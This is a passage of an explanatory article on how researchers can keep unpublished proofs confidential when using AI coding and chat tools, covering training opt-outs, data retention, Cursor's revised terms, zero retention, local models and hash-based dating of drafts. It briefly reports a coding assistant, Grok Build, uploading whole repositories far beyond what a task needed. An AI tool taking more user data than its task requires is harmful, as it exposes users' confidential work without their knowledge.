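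Deleting a conversation helps only partly. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. The first exception matters most here because OpenAI said de-identified data might have helped its models. The legal exception has also applied. Willison (2025) explains in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that a court hearing the *New York Times* lawsuit made the company keep even private chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The judge ended that requirement in October 2025, but the logs OpenAI had already saved remained accessible.

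ChatGPT also has temporary chats, which are better suited to quick questions than to year-long projects. OpenAI doesn't train on them but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

OpenAI's staff and contractors may read personal users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve models. Opting out prevents only the last of these uses. The company says it logs every access. It advises users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use, which would include an unpublished proof they want to keep confidential.

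By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from business accounts, university accounts on the Edu plan, or its API, the interface through which programmers send requests directly to a model. However, an organisation can choose to share its data with OpenAI, for a single project or for the whole organisation, so a researcher with a university account should ask the administrator whether sharing is on.

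In July 2026 OpenAI began offering academics free accounts on similar terms. *OpenAI's Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* sets out a plan to reach 100,000 researchers at selected institutions through 2027, starting with 10,000 in summer 2026. The accounts include Codex, and OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default. Each researcher can invite up to four collaborators, but only from the same institution, so Buckmaster could not have invited Alpöge. The programme also started about ten months into their project.

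Other companies draw a similar line between personal and business plans. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on chats and Claude Code sessions from personal accounts whose owners allow it. It keeps those sessions for up to five years, or 30 days if the user refuses. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would start training on data from individual Copilot plans in April unless the user opted out. In its 2025 privacy notice for the free version of Gemini Code Assist, Google warned that human reviewers might read prompts and code, and asked users not to submit anything confidential. In *Antigravity data training opt out*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying user of the company's Antigravity coding tool complained that Google was training on private code, but gave no evidence.

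| Tool and plan | Training on the user's work | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Earlier conversations, rated conversations, and full Codex environments, which have a separate setting |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | No, unless the organisation opts in | Whatever the organisation chooses to share |
| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days |
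| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | No, by default | Drafts that collaborators elsewhere put into other accounts |
| Claude and Claude Code, personal (2025 terms) | If the user's setting allows it | Sessions used for training, for up to five years |
| GitHub Copilot, individual (from April 2026) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Prompts, outputs and snippets of code |
| Gemini Code Assist, free (2025 terms) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Prompts and code that human reviewers read |
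| Cursor, Privacy Mode on (June 2026 terms) | No | Prompts that trigger abuse detectors, and data from indexed files |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode off (June 2026 terms) | Yes | Code, prompts and editing actions |

### The dispute over Cursor's terms

Cursor is a code editor that sends requests to models from several companies, so a draft usually passes through Cursor's servers as well as the model provider's, even if the user has a direct account with the provider. According to *Cursor's Data Use & Privacy Overview*, when Privacy Mode is on, Cursor doesn't train on the user's work, and its agreements with model providers normally stop them from storing or training on it. If the user lets Cursor index a project for searching, the company may still keep file names and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content. *Defra's Cursor*, the British environment ministry's guidance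 for its programmers, says that Privacy Mode is on by default for business accounts, but Free and Pro users have to turn it on themselves.

These terms became contentious in the summer of 2026, when SpaceX was buying Cursor. SpaceX owns a competing AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, so Cursor's customers would soon be sending their work to a company that trained its own models, as Codex users already did. On August 17 Cursor launched Origin, a code-hosting service. TNW's Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026) that Origin was on by default for paid plans and that Cursor had published no data terms for it.

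Cursor also kept revising its existing terms. *ConductAtlas' Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview (2026)*, from a service that tracks changes to company policies, records that by August 29 Cursor had removed two sentences about embeddings and metadata. On September 3 it added Meta to the list of AI providers whose retention policies users should read. In October, according to ConductAtlas, Cursor removed an explicit statement that it does not sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising.

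None of these edits allowed Cursor to train on code from customers with Privacy Mode on. But a user who had read the terms in June would have had to reread them several times by October to keep up with the changes. Sometimes the published terms didn't specify whether Privacy Mode applied. In a Cursor forum thread titled *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, the user yu-iskw asked whether Privacy Mode covered Grok Bot, a new SpaceX product available through Cursor accounts, and was told that it did.

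A more serious report came in October, when The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* described how engineers found a potential problem while developing Grok Bot. An investigation doesn't establish that any data reached SpaceX, but Cursor's staff apparently couldn't rule it out without one, even with access to their own systems.

### What guards against each kind of leak

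A draft or its idea can leak through model training, staff who read it, a security breach or colleagues who talk about it. A measure that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

| Measure | Training | Staff access | Breach | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training opt-out | Covers new conversations | At OpenAI, removes one of four reasons for access | No protection | No protection |
| Business terms | Excludes the work by default | Can add limits and access records | Some, if the contract shortens storage | No protection |
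| Zero retention | Leaves almost nothing to train on | Leaves little to read | Leaves little to steal | No protection |
| Model run locally | Keeps the draft from the provider | Keeps the draft from the provider's staff | Depends on the researcher's own security | No protection |

The best protection against a breach is to send less data and have the provider keep it for less time. But users may not know how much they are sending. In July 2026 a security researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading whole code repositories to the company's storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A mathematician who kept ten years of notes in one repository could have lost control of all of them by asking for help with a single lemma.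 Keeping each project in its own folder, with only the files the tool needs, would limit how much could be uploaded.

Zero retention means the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and keeps neither. OpenAI offers it to API customers who apply and get approval. Even then, Wu notes, some API functions may store data they need to work, and any outside tools the customer connects have their own retention rules.

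A provider can also withdraw zero retention. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and outputs for those models for 30 days to look for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements. According to Anthropic's *Covered models*, eligible customers could keep zero retention only by staying with older models. A researcher who needed zero retention to keep unpublished work confidential would have had to give up the strongest model.

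Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement around the beginning of September, after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It planned a system in which business customers would keep the records on their own servers or with a cloud company. In August OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse without retaining prompts. Both changes are for businesses, so they do little for a researcher with a personal subscription. OpenAI's other reforms that autumn, the mathematicians' advisory group and the shepherds, deal with how it publishes proofs and don't change what happens to customers' drafts.

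### Running a model locally

Running a model on the researcher's own computer keeps the draft from the provider, as long as every tool it uses also runs locally. Wu warns that many supposedly local assistants still call a web search or a remote server and send part of the user's work with the request. The researcher also becomes responsible for security in place of the provider. A stolen laptop without disk encryption or a forgotten cloud backup could expose more than OpenAI would.

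The larger drawback is reduced capability. Some of the most capable downloadable models have about a trillion parameters. Even if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, such a model needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A university could run it on a shared server, but its administrators would then have access to the drafts. A smaller model fits on a desktop but is much less likely to help with a new proof.

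Wu therefore recommends that researchers do routine and confidential work locally. They would use a stronger cloud model only when the extra capability is worth the exposure, and would send it an abstract question instead of the whole draft.

This advice is sensible, but Buckmaster and Alpöge would have found it hard to follow. They used Codex heavily for write-ups and audits, and a model can't check a long proof without access to it. An abstract question can also reveal the most valuable part of the research. "How can I make the force smooth in time in a layered construction?" contains no draft text, but a fluid specialist would know from it what the pair were attempting.

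### Gossip

Privacy settings don't stop colleagues from talking, and a rumour can be harmful even if it contains no mathematics. Collaborators can agree whom to tell and how much, and ask those people not to pass it on. But this adds to the secrecy that Tao has warned about.

Publishing sooner works better, because a rumour about a proof does no harm once the proof is public. If Alpöge and Buckmaster had posted their Euler proof with a rough explanation as soon as Lean accepted it, they would have secured priority before OpenAI started. They would have given up the weeks they wanted to make it readable, and perhaps a head start on Navier–Stokes.

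### Proving possession without disclosure

Researchers who aren't ready to publish can date a draft with a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash. With current methods, finding a second file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, too many to be feasible.

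To date a draft D, the author:

1. chooses a long random string r and keeps it with the draft;
2. computes h = SHA-256(r, D), the fingerprint of the two joined together;
3. publishes h somewhere that records the date independently, such as a public forum or a timestamping service;
4. reveals r and D later, so that anyone can recompute h and compare it with the published value.

The random string stops people from confirming a guess about what the note says. Without it, someone who suspected that a short note read "Euler blows up with a smooth force" could hash that sentence and see whether the fingerprints matched. ConductAtlas uses the same basic method for companies' terms. It publishes a SHA-256 fingerprint of each version of Cursor's page and the time it captured that version, so a later dispute over the wording needn't depend on memory.

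One fingerprint can also cover many files. For a week's work of 60 files, the author hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left to publish. To reveal one file later and keep the other 59 private, the author needs to release only that file, its random string and about six of the intermediate hashes.

A dated hash helps establish later whose idea came first, but it doesn't stop a provider from using the draft. It also doesn't show who wrote the file, and an author could hash ten contradictory guesses and later reveal only the right one. A complete Lean proof is much harder to fake in this way, because anyone can run it to check it.

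Mathematicians have long been able to record unpublished results by depositing them in a sealed envelope. Wolfgang Doeblin sent one to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in February 1940, while serving in the French army, and died that June. When the academy opened it in 2000, it found results on random processes that anticipated part of Kiyosi Itô's later work. The deposit established what Doeblin had known, but by then mathematicians had learned the subject from Itô.

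### A year of drafts on two personal plans

Suppose Anna and Ben, at different universities, start a project on January 1. Each has a personal ChatGPT plan with the training setting on and puts the latest draft into Codex every week. On September 1, they both switch it off. They find the main idea in November and finish in December.

By September, Anna and Ben have entered about 35 of the year's 52 weekly drafts. OpenAI may already have selected some of these for training, and the opt-out doesn't cover those. Deleting the old conversations, as *Solanasis' AI Training Opt-Out Guide* recommends, would reduce what a future breach or employee could expose. But it doesn't remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from their accounts, and it can't undo any training already done.

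Deletion also destroys evidence. If Anna and Ben later want to know whether a model learned from their drafts, they will need to show exactly what they sent and when. Before deleting the sessions, they should save them on an encrypted drive and publish a hash of the archive. A hash published in September proves only that the archive existed by September, even if the sessions in it are dated January.

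The November idea is better protected, because new conversations fall under the opt-out. Several ordinary mistakes could still expose it:

- Ben clicks thumbs-up on a good answer, which allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation.
- Anna continues a conversation from March. OpenAI's promise covers "new conversations", and it isn't clear whether new messages in an old one count.
- One of them has allowed training on full environments in Codex, and the ChatGPT opt-out doesn't change that setting.
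- Only Anna switches training off, and Ben puts the same draft into his account.

Even if they avoid all of these, OpenAI still stores the sessions, and its staff may read them for security, support or legal reasons. Moving to business accounts in September would exclude later work from training by default, but not the 35 drafts already in their personal accounts. An API account with zero retention would also reduce the risk of staff access and breaches, if OpenAI approved it. Under the academic programme, Anna could not invite Ben, so each would have to qualify separately.

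If Anna and Ben ran a local model from November, OpenAI would never receive the main idea, but the pair might take longer to find it, or not find it at all. If Ben told a colleague over dinner that they had solved the problem, none of these choices would keep that secret.

The September opt-out from training protected the most important part of the work because the valuable idea came in November. If the first 35 drafts had already contained that idea, opting out would have been mostly too late.

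### Whether a promise is enough

Many specialists would say that business terms are enough, and Wu presents their argument fairly. A serious business contract includes a promise not to train on the customer's data, limits on storage, encryption and records of who had access. The realistic alternative is to run a weaker model on one's own computer, which may be badly set up. A provider that secretly trained on business customers' data could also lose those customers and face lawsuits. Wu accepts that this argument holds for most organisations most of the time.

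Contractual protection is less convincing for a result that could make a researcher's career, because a contract gives the customer a claim only after the damage is done and no way to detect it. After the Grok Build uploads, Elon Musk promised that SpaceXAI would delete all the data "completely and utterly", but Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify this.

OpenAI itself has refused to rely on a contract with a competitor. On August 28 it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI was objecting to one partner rather than to contracts in general. Still, it could stop supplying models once it lost trust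 in SpaceX, while a researcher who stops trusting a provider can't take back a year of drafts.

A stronger guarantee is technically possible. Some server chips can compute a fingerprint of the software they are running and sign it with a key built into the chip. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published list of approved software. It sends the prompt only if both checks pass, encrypted so that only that server can read it. If outside experts have confirmed that the approved software discards every prompt, the user has evidence, before sending a prompt, that it will not be kept. Apple introduced a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The user still has to trust the chip maker and the experts, but does not have to rely entirely on the provider's word.

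Popular AI raises the harder question of whether the maker of a closed model can prove where the model's ideas came from. A server that demonstrably discards prompts would partly answer it by showing that a particular draft never entered the training data, but it couldn't show that nobody at the company had heard about the draft from a friend.

For most unpublished work, the terms of a business or academic plan are good enough, and much better than those of a personal plan with the default settings. Verifiable deletion or a local model matters most in the few weeks between a breakthrough and its publication, when a leak can do the most harm. For Buckmaster and Alpöge, this period ran from August 15 to September 7, when they were using Codex to write up the proofs.
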